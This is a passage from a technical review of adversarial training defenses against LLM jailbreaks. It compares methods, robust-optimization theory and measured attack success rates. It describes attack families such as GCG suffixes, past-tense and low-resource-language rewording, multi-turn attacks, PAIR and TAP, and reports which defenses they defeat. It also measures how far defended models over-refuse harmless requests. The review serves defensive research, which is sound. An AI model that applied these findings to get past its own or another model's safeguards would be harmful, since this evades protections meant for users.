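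*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates jailbroken activations without any jailbreak examples. Its inner step starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and extends them along directions an algorithm finds without labels. The outer step trains a small add-on that pushes these simulated states back toward refusal and leaves harmless requests alone. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known families of jailbreaks. In the paper's measurements, the simulated states also covered more of the space occupied by real jailbreaks as training progressed. This is more direct evidence of coverage than a success rate, but it applies only to the jailbreaks in the comparison.

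| Method | What the inner step changes | What limits it | Does it train on attacks that someone could type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix | Suffix length, search steps | Yes |
| CAT | Token embeddings | A radius for each token | No |
| LAT | Activations at four layers | A radius for each layer | No |
| ReFAT | Activations along one direction | One fixed operation | No |
| MixAT | Wording, then embeddings | 40 strategies, then a radius | Partly |
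| Circuit breakers | Nothing | No inner search | No |
| Simulated jailbreaks | Activations | Directions found by an algorithm | No |

### An embedding ball contains almost no text

CAT's set is easy to write down, but it contains hardly any prompts. Its radius is 10% of the average embedding size, so the ball around one token reaches another of average size only if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point the same way, is at least 0.995. Dékány and colleagues note that changed embeddings generally don't match any tokens. The set also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't include a request with a suffix added. CAT does protect models against suffix attacks, even though the set it trains on excludes them.

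Xhonneux and colleagues call this extrapolation. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.99 between models' loss under the embedding attack and their loss under GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies, under the standard test, that the calculation included only four models. The correlation also covers extrapolation to only one attack, GCG.

Two years later, Fu and Wang (2026) offered a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified, linear transformer that reads a list of numerical examples and predicts the value of a new one. The attacker can alter the last few examples, much as a suffix alters the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as the training radius in the embedding space grows.

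If the embedding step stretches any input change by at most a factor $\sigma$, a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in embedding space covers every input change up to $\epsilon/\sigma$. Small balls cover real attacks in the simplified model because inputs there vary smoothly. In actual text, replacing even one token is a jump that a small ball may not cover. The theorem therefore gives a reason why training on embedding attacks can help against suffixes, but it doesn't show which suffixes a given radius covers, and it doesn't address rewording.

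The ball's limits matter most for distant rewordings. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the usual training requests are nearly all commands, beginning with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Their own models and R2D2 tended to refuse such commands but accept the same requests when phrased politely. R2D2 had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form, so it refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request for dangerous instructions.

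Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error that explain this. Search error occurs when the inner step misses the most damaging change near a training request, and a data gap occurs when nothing in training resembles the attacker's request. A perfect search inside the ball around each training request would eliminate search error but would not fix the data gap. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, tries to close the gap by generating more varied harmful requests and then searching around them.

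### A search that stops early

The inner search can also fall short within its own set. If $a_k$ is the attack that it finds after $k$ steps, then for any model

$$L(\theta,a_k)\ \le\ \max_{a\in U}L(\theta,a)$$

Training reduces the left side, but a claim about every attack in $U$ requires the right side to be low. The difference between the two sides is the inner-search gap. The training loss doesn't show how large this gap is, since the loss may fall either because the model has become safer or because the search has become worse at attacking it.

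During R2D2's training, an attack that stayed in the pool for all 500 updates would have received only about 22 visits on average, or 111 search steps, and most attacks would have had fewer because of the resets. By comparison, Dékány and colleagues gave GCG 500 steps when they tested models. They also used fewer steps in training, only 100, when they added suffixes to MixAT. Even then, with suffixes in only a tenth of the training mix, training took about five times as long.

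Robustness also depends on which model the training attacks are generated against. Dékány and colleagues trained a version of MixAT on attacks generated once, against the original model, instead of renewing them during training. Both versions used the same kinds of attack, so a description of the attack set alone would not have distinguished them. But without renewal, the share of harmful requests that at least one test attack could break rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

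More steps don't always help, however. Xhonneux and colleagues tried one large search step instead of ten and gained about as much robustness, with slightly worse results on ordinary tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG made little progress against the finished R2D2 model even with more steps. That suggests a small gap against GCG itself, but a better search might find suffixes that GCG misses.

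Hu and colleagues removed the limit on the radius, setting it to infinity in principle and ten million in the code. They limited the attack only by its number of steps, which was 20 for Llama 3 and 40 for Qwen, a larger model. With an infinite radius, $U$ would contain every possible embedding, including those of harmless requests that the model is supposed to answer. Training covers only the points that the attack reaches in those steps. These points depend on the step size, the starting request and the model's gradients at that moment, so no radius describes the set.

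### What a larger set costs

Operations researchers call a loss like the drug company's $525 the "price of robustness", after a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. For a jailbreak defense, much of the loss consists of refusals of harmless requests.

Only some models withstand every attack in $U$, and adding attacks can only disqualify more of them, so the highest rate at which any remaining model answers harmless requests can't rise. Adversarial training doesn't find the model with the highest rate, and its results don't always follow this rule. Dékány and colleagues compared several methods on Zephyr, using 40 harmful requests and XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that often sound harmful.

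| Training | What the attacks in training were | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.8% | 100% |
| PAP-AT | Rewordings | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| R2D2 | Suffixes | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT | Balls around plain requests | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| DualAT | Rewordings, and balls around plain requests | 47.2% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | Balls around both plain and reworded requests | 74.0% | 15.0% |
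| MixAT with GCG | The same, plus balls around suffix attacks | 56.4% | 7.5% |

MixAT's attack set includes every attack in DualAT's, yet the MixAT model answered far more harmless requests. At least in DualAT's case, the training recipe reduced compliance with harmless requests more than covering its attack set required. Adding suffixes to MixAT lowered this compliance by almost 18 points on Zephyr, while attacks succeeded on three fewer requests out of 40. On Llama 3, the same addition raised compliance from 40.0% to 47.6%. The results are too noisy, and the recipes too different, to assign a fixed loss of compliance to each attack family.

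Xhonneux and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only $\epsilon$ for one training method. Larger values generally made the model more robust but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At the extremes, some models were highly robust but useless, while others scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original model but were less robust.

Exam scores can also fail to show that a defended model refuses harmless requests. R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, almost the same as undefended Zephyr, but answered only 30% of 40 simple, harmless requests phrased like its harmful training data. Testers usually run MMLU without chat formatting, so a model that refuses too much in conversation can still score well.

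Teams report different effects of LAT on compliance with harmless requests, even when they use the same test set. Three teams used XSTest to test Llama 3 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT and released. Yu and colleagues found that compliance rose from 97.2% for the original model to 98.0%. Dékány and colleagues found a fall from 98.0% to 63.6%, and Hu and colleagues a fall from 66.0% to 44.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a fall of only 0.2 points, on harmless requests they generated themselves. The results may differ partly because Yu and colleagues scored compliance using models built to judge whether answers are harmful, which may be poor at detecting refusals.

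Training on examples from a benchmark can also inflate a defense's score on it. ReFAT's compliance on XSTest was 97.6%, but its training included 150 other examples from XSTest. Hu and colleagues warn that circuit breakers were also trained on XSTest, so their high score there is weak evidence of how they handle other harmless requests.

Some developers try to recover the lost compliance afterward. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model much as ReFAT does, but remove only the parts of the refusal direction that are most consistent across requests. When the model is in use, they use a simple classifier to detect requests that seem harmful but aren't, and shift the activations of those requests toward those of harmless ones. This could recover some compliance, but it also changes which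 attacks the defense actually covers. An attacker who can make the classifier mistake a harmful request for a harmless one would get the same shift, so a full account of the defense has to include the classifier's mistakes.

### Working out the set from a recipe

A reader can reconstruct a defense's effective set, at least roughly, in five steps:

1. Describe the harmful requests in the training data, including their topics, language and phrasing.
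2. Write down what the inner step may change, and by how much.
3. Work out which of those changes an attacker could actually send.
4. Check how long the search ran, and whether it kept attacking the model as the model changed.
5. Compare the result with tests. Add families of attack that the model resisted without training on them, and remove those that got through.

CAT on Zephyr is a useful case because its recipe is public. The harmful requests came from HarmBench's training collection, and most were commands. The search could change each token's embedding by up to 7.5% of the average embedding size and could not add tokens. Within these limits, almost the only inputs that correspond to actual text are the original requests. The search ran for ten steps and attacked the current model at every update, so there is no sign of the weakness that Dékány and colleagues found when they reused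 old attacks.

Judged only by its training recipe, CAT covers little more than plain requests like those in its training data. But when Dékány and colleagues attacked the released model, GCG and jailbreak templates written by people each succeeded on only 5% of the 40 harmful requests. Both families belong in the effective set if the makers tolerate that failure rate. Persuasive rewordings succeeded on 40%, and TAP, in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompts, succeeded on 42.5%, so neither belongs in the set.

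It is less clear whether CAT covers PAIR, a similar attack that also revises its prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against CAT and 40% against R2D2, while Dékány and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Until someone explains the difference, CAT's developers can't safely count PAIR as covered. The recipe also doesn't indicate any training on conversations, images or retrieved web pages, and these tests don't cover them either.

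## How does robustness fall outside the trained set?

No developer can train on everything an attacker might send, so users need to know how much protection remains when an attack falls outside the trained set. A small mistake in describing the set does little harm if protection weakens slowly, but if protection drops sharply just outside it, an attacker only has to find where the set ends. Most of the theory comes from image classification and operations research, and researchers have tested language models along only a few dimensions.

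### Source and target attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) distinguish the source threat model $S$, the attacks a developer trains against, from the target threat model $T$, the attacks the model later faces. For an input $x$, $S(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that training allows for, and $T(x)$ contains every version the attacker could send. The hard case is where $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

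Let $L_S(f)$ be the loss of a model $f$ when an attacker always picks the worst version in $S(x)$, averaged over all the inputs the model will meet. $L_T(f)$ is the same average for $T$. During training, the developer can compute only $\hat L_S(f)$, the average over the training examples. The difference between this figure and the loss that the attacker can cause has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]$$

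The sample gap, $L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)$, exists because the developer trains on only a sample of possible inputs, and it usually shrinks as that sample grows. The threat-model gap, $L_T(f)-L_S(f)$, exists because the attacker can use attacks that training left out. Suppose the loss is 0.10 on the training examples, 0.13 on new inputs under the same attacks, and 0.60 under the attacker's wider set of attacks. The total gap is 0.50, and unlimited data of the same kind would remove only about 0.03 of it.

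To limit the threat-model gap, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a part $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a part $g$, which turns the features into an answer. They define the variation of $h$ as

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

This is the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. Their bound is then

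$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and of $g$. (A Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes.) The reasoning takes only a few steps. The unaltered input belongs to both sets, so $L_S$ is at least the loss without an attack. Moving from the unaltered input to the worst version in $T$ shifts the features by at most the variation. That shifts the answer by at most $\sigma$ times as much, and the loss by at most $\rho$ times as much again. With $\rho=1$, $\sigma=2$ and a variation of 0.15, the wider attacks can add at most 0.3 to the loss.

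But the developer doesn't know $T$ and can measure variation only over $S$. Dai and colleagues relate variation over $T$ to variation over $S$ with an expansion function $s$, which must satisfy $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every $h$ that the type of model allows. The function $s$ must also increase with its input and fall to zero as its input does. If $s(v)=3v$, for example, halving the variation over the source set also halves the bound on the threat-model gap.

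Without a known, finite expansion function, the developer can't use a measurement over $S$ to bound the gap. Sometimes no such function exists. For example, if the developer trains on no attacks, $S(x)$ contains only $x$, so the variation over $S$ is zero for every model, while the variation over $T$ could be anything. Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line expansion function exists for certain linear feature extractors when the attack sets are norm balls. For neural networks they have only measurements. They plotted variation over $S$ against variation over $T$ for 315 saved versions of an image network, and a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict real losses poorly.

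The bound guarantees little about jailbreaks. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original request, so $T(x)$ could include almost any text. The features then have to vary a great deal across $T(x)$, because a useful model must distinguish a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe. With that much variation, the bound allows almost any loss.

The image experiments are more informative than the bound. Dai and colleagues trained a network to recognize ten kinds of object while an attacker changed the pixels within a ball of radius 0.5. The network labeled 66.65% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 34.72% when they doubled the radius. At the original radius, accuracy fell to 0.76% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly, but stayed at 66.52% when the attacker could also change the colors. Training had included neither warping nor recoloring, so an attack's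 absence from training did not predict whether it would work.

The developer can influence this decline without knowing the target set. Adding a penalty on variation over the original ball raised accuracy under warping to 34.40% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points.

### Putting a rate on the decline

Ordinary robust optimization gives no guarantee outside $U$. In *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) proposed a version that does. Their example is a communication network. Building one that handles an exceptional surge with no extra delay would cost too much, but losing much of that traffic would be unacceptable. A sensible planner would ask for normal delays under normal traffic and longer but limited delays during a surge.

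In the notation used for jailbreak defenses, their requirement is

$$L(\theta,a)\le t+\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(a,U)\quad\text{for every possible } a$$

The planner chooses $\alpha$, the fastest acceptable rate of decline, then looks for the $\theta$ that allows the lowest $t$. Inside $U$ the distance is zero, so $t$ is the usual worst-case guarantee. Outside $U$, the permitted loss rises above $t$ at rate $\alpha$ as the distance grows. Letting $\alpha$ grow without limit recovers ordinary robust optimization. Ben-Tal and colleagues called this formulation the comprehensive robust counterpart. Later work, such as *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019), calls it the globalized robust counterpart.

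Suppose a provider has to choose between two defenses, and that attacks can lie up to five steps outside the declared set.

| Defense | Worst failure rate inside the set | Increase per step outside | Failure rate five steps outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6 points | 34% |
| B | 7% | 1 point | 12% |

Ordinary robust optimization selects A because it uses only the rate inside the set. If the provider sets $\alpha$ at 2 points per step, the choice changes to B, which needs only $t=7\%$. A needs $t=24\%$, because $t+2d$ must be at least $4+6d$ for every distance $d$ up to 5. B is the better choice unless nearly all attacks stay within 0.6 of a step of the set.

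Robust satisficing starts from the other end. The planner fixes an acceptable target $\tau$ and looks for the decision that exceeds it most slowly as conditions get worse. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, introduced the framework, and Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, extended an earlier version of it. In its simplest form, it is

$$\min_{\theta,\,k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,a)]\le \tau+k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } P$$

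Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the planner's data, $P$ is any distribution that might be the true one, and $\Delta$ is a distance between them. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) has a version for single outcomes, which is closer to the example of the two defenses. With a target of 10%, defense A needs $k=4.8$ points per step and defense B needs only 0.4, so B is much better. With a target of 5%, A is the only option because B misses the target even inside the trained set.

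A provider may find the target easier to choose than $\alpha$. It can ask what failure rate it would accept, and then how quickly it would exceed that rate if it had misjudged the attackers. The target must also be achievable, so Ramachandra and colleagues require it to be at least the lowest average loss that any decision achieves on the existing data.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a language model. Ben-Tal and colleagues' efficient methods need constraints with a simple mathematical structure, which a neural network lacks. Testers can estimate $\alpha$ or $k$ by attacking the model at several distances, but a better attack at the same distance would raise the estimate.

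### What would distance mean for a prompt?

A measure of distance from the trained set is useful if failures tend to become more common as the distance grows, and if testers can compute it without first seeing whether the attack works. The number of tokens in a suffix and the number of turns in a conversation both meet the second condition. Finding a useful distance for reworded prompts is harder. Sentence embeddings give texts with similar meanings similar numbers, so a distance based on them would be near zero for a faithful paraphrase, and therefore for many successful jailbreaks.

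One could also measure distance inside the model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, although their activations still contained enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers took the direction that represents harmfulness in widely used languages and added it to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. This restored refusals in the languages with less training data, but the added vector had to be larger than in the widely used ones.

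The size of the push needed could serve as a distance, and it is at least related to the cause of the failure. But measuring it requires access to the model's activations, and it changes whenever the developer retrains the model, so an attacker's prompt could be near one version of a model and far from the next.

A single number may also be the wrong goal. Ben-Tal and colleagues allow the planner to split the uncertain data into blocks, each with its own normal range and its own rate:

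$$L(\theta,a)\le t+\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,\mathrm{dist}_\ell(a_\ell,U_\ell)$$

For prompts, the blocks could be suffix length, wording, language and number of turns. Suppose a defense fails at most 5% of the time inside its set, and this limit rises at a rate of 0.2 percentage points per extra suffix token and 4 points per extra turn. An attack with 50 extra tokens and three extra turns may then succeed at most 27% of the time. Adding the terms is a strong commitment because a defense may resist long suffixes and long conversations separately but fail when an attacker combines them. The makers would then have to raise the rates or give up the formula.

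### Longer suffixes

Suffix length gives a natural measure of how far an attack is from the trained set, and both a theorem and a fairly full set of measurements describe how robustness carries over from one length to another. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether training on short suffixes, which take less compute to generate, also protects a model against long ones.

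Their theorem concerns the same kind of simplified, one-layer transformer that Fu and Wang later used to study embedding attacks. Here the attacker adds $M$ examples to the end of the list that the model reads, and alters each by a limited amount. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error against $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

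where $N$ is the number of original examples and $d$ is the number of features in each. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack, and it stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. To withstand a suffix four times as long, the developer needs to train on suffixes only twice as long.

The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original list and that the size of each alteration grows with the square root of $d$. It also assumes that training runs for an unlimited time, in infinitely small steps, on a formula that overestimates the adversarial loss. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and its $O$ notation hides the constants, so nobody can use it to calculate how many tokens of training a real chatbot needs.

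Fu and colleagues therefore also trained real models. They used GCG, the token search from earlier sections, to generate training suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. An attack on a request counted as successful if the judge marked any of ten responses as harmful. The success rates for Vicuna-13B, the largest model they trained, were as follows.

| Suffixes in training | 5 tokens in test | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
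|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

The failure rate of the model trained on five-token suffixes rises steadily as the test suffix gets longer, then levels off at about 70%, still below the undefended model's rate. The model trained on 20-token suffixes shows no rise over the lengths tested. This fits the square-root relation. The ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ never exceeds 0.55 for the 20-token model, and the five-token model reaches that ratio at a suffix of seven or eight tokens, where its failure rate is still below about 20%.

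These figures also show that a single rate can describe a decline poorly. If the declared set is suffixes of up to five tokens and $t$ is 11%, the five-token model needs $\alpha=1.6$ points per token, because failures rise fastest just outside the set. At 120 tokens, this would allow a failure rate of 195%, while the measured rate is 68%. With a satisficing target of 20%, the required $\alpha$ drops to 0.94 points per token, which is still far too pessimistic for long suffixes. A table of measured failure rates would be more informative to a user than either value of $\alpha$.

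The relation is much less reliable for attacks other than GCG. In all five smaller models, the correlation between the ratio and GCG's success rate was above 0.7. On Llama 3, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST, another suffix attack, and zero for a third called GCQ. Training had reduced the success of some other attacks almost to zero, so there was no correlation to find.

Longer training suffixes also brought no clear benefit against PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt. Training on five-token suffixes reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 53%, and training on longer ones gave rates between 42% and 55% with no clear trend. But the success rate of DeepInception, a fixed role-play template, fell from 76% to 39% with five-token training, to 15% with ten tokens, and to zero with 20 or more. Neither attack uses a suffix, so both are outside the trained set, yet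 the defense's robustness to them differed widely.

### Tense and language

Attackers can also make changes that have no natural length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewritings for each request and counted it as broken if any of them worked. They then repeated the test with the future tense. According to their GPT-4 judge, the success rates were:

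| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

These models date from 2024, and developers have since had time to train on the published weakness, but the results are still useful evidence of how training generalizes. R2D2 had been adversarially trained against GCG suffixes, which gave it little protection against past-tense rewriting. A single past-tense rewrite broke GPT-4o on 57% of requests, so the repeated attempts don't explain the failures.

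Results on GPT-4o also show why the number of changed words is a poor measure of distance. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried suffixes that GCG had found by attacking Vicuna, they succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewriting succeeded on 65% under the same judge, which was stricter than GPT-4. A search aimed at GPT-4o might have found better suffixes, but the model resisted a string of strange tokens better than a small grammatical change. The direction of the change also mattered. Rewriting a request in the past tense is as large a grammatical change from the present as rewriting it in the future tense, but the two success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by a factor of ten. Ben-Tal and colleagues' framework can represent this because it allows a step in one direction to count for more than an equal step in the other.

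Robustness fell more for some requests than for others. If every request had the same independent 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 20 attempts, but 12% did not. The attack worked nearly every time on hacking and fraud requests for most models, and less often on harassment and disinformation requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these last two kinds of request contain more obvious warning words, which the model can detect in any tense.

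Separate layers of defense can share this weakness. The input filter in front of OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. A provider that estimated the combined protection by multiplying the layers' failure rates on direct requests would have greatly overestimated it.

The gap was easy to close once someone had found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When the past-tense examples made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to extend protection against the past-tense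 attack to requests outside the fine-tuning data.

Translation has a similar history. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating requests into languages with little training data worked about as well as much more sophisticated jailbreaks. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, an older test of this weakness, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe responses in rare and common languages differed by at most one percentage point.

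That makes language alone a weak attack against these models, at least for single messages, though this may not hold in longer conversations. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested older commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Single translated messages were ineffective, but conversations over several turns succeeded 60.0% to 78.2% of the time in Afrikaans, depending on the model, and 52.7% to 83.6% of the time in English, so most of the effect came from the extra turns. When people replaced the automated attacker, the average success rate across all languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translation. A tester with poor translations would therefore have underestimated how far protection falls.

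A low attack success rate in a rare language can also mean that the model isn't fluent in it. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), attacks on small models generally worked better in widely used languages than in rare ones, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-4. The likely reason was that the small models couldn't write coherent text in languages such as Swahili. This protection would disappear as the models improved.

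### Training on a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues see past-tense and translated requests as examples of the data gap that Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) is meant to close. In Dai and colleagues' terms, this view reclassifies the failure from a threat-model gap to a sample gap, which more varied data can reduce. DAT generates that data with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. The model can therefore start from a harmful answer and produce prompts that might have led to it.

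For each harmful behavior in the training data, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then ran the embedding attack from continuous adversarial training (CAT) around each of these prompts. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big(\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda L_{KL}$$

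where $y$ is a harmful answer from the dataset $D$, $x$ is a generated prompt, $\delta$ is a change to its embeddings, and $y_r$ is a refusal. The last term is the penalty for departing from the original model's behavior on ordinary prompts.

They also prove a bound on how misleading the generated prompts can be. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the generated prompts and the real prompts that lead to the same harmful answer, averaged over answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

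$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over one kind of prompt. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. With $\varepsilon=1$, they could differ by 2, which is the entire range and therefore no restriction.

We can't measure $\varepsilon$ directly because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. The training procedure also departs from the theorem. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that had limited the loss in CAT, so $M$ has no clear value. Even if the theorem's assumptions held, it would only apply to an average over natural prompts, and an attacker who always sends one rare prompt could do much better than that average.

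The experiments used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. A request counted as broken if any candidate prompt in an attack worked. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
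| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

CAT's results show that robustness can fall sharply just outside the effective attack set. The model resisted GCG on 96% of requests and gave no harmful answers to plain requests, even with 1,000 responses sampled for each. But 1,024 diffusion-generated prompts broke it on 88% of requests. The number of attempts was nearly the same, so the different wording must account for most of the fall.

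DAT's any-attack rate of 36% is much lower than any other in the table, but the comparison favors it. Hu and colleagues generated the prompts for their hardest test with the same diffusion method they used for DAT's training data. The test therefore lies partly inside DAT's trained set but outside those of CAT and the other earlier methods. The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so the result does show that protection carries over to new requests, but not to a new way of writing prompts.

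Leaving out the diffusion test removes most of DAT's advantage. On the other four attacks, the combined rate would be 13–17% for CAT, 8–18% for DAT, and 4–10% for MixAT with GCG, depending on how much the successes overlap. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as reasons for developing DAT, but their main comparison includes neither.

The version trained on diffusion prompts without the embedding attack had the lowest failure rate on diffusion prompts, at 23%, but random edits still succeeded on 88% of requests. Training on diffusion prompts protects against unfamiliar wording, while the embedding attack protects against small changes to a familiar prompt, so neither can replace the other.

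Protection did improve gradually as the training data became more varied. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behavior from 1 to 16, and the success rate of the diffusion test fell from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective prompts left a success rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

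### Gradual for familiar changes, unpredictable for new ones

The evidence for a gradual decline comes from attacks that use more of something training already included, such as a longer suffix or larger pixel changes. A developer can measure that decline and report its rate, at least for the search method used in the test. The abrupt falls come from changes of a different kind, such as a new tense, a warped image or prompts from an unfamiliar generator, and even the smallest such change may be enough to defeat the defense.

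Robustness does not fall against every new kind of attack, as recoloring and DeepInception show. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense from November, offers a stronger counterexample. It adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, still rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% for a version trained on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. An average this high could still include one family of attacks that often succeeds, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that protection ends where the training data ends.

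A better predictor of failure may be whether an attack weakens the internal signal that the defense relies on. The work on rare languages suggests how this could produce sudden failures. The harmfulness signal was weaker in those languages but still present, and the models often failed to act on it. If a model refuses only when the signal exceeds some threshold, a slight weakening will stop it from refusing some requests and leave its response to others unchanged. The average refusal rate would still fall smoothly, because different requests cross the threshold at different points. The steady rise in Vicuna-13B's failure rate, from 11% to about 70%, could therefore be made up of abrupt failures on individual requests. An attacker with a single request cares only about when the defense fails on that request, which the average doesn't show.

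## What does an attack success rate establish?

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over harmful goals, attacks and model responses, scored by a judge that sometimes makes mistakes. In symbols,

$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid a(g))}\big[J(g,y)\big]$$

where $g$ is a goal from the collection $D$, $a$ is an attack from the attack distribution $P$, and $a(g)$ is the resulting prompt. The defended system $f$ returns a response $y$, which can vary from one run to the next, and $J(g,y)$ is 1 if the judge counts it as a success and 0 otherwise. Testers choose the goals, the attacks, the number of responses and the judge. Any of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points without any change to the defense.

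### Goals and judges

A high attack success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if the test uses requests that the developer doesn't want to block. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) reviewed an earlier evaluation built on 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. The tested models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed.

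The judge adds errors of its own. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the test reports is then, on average,

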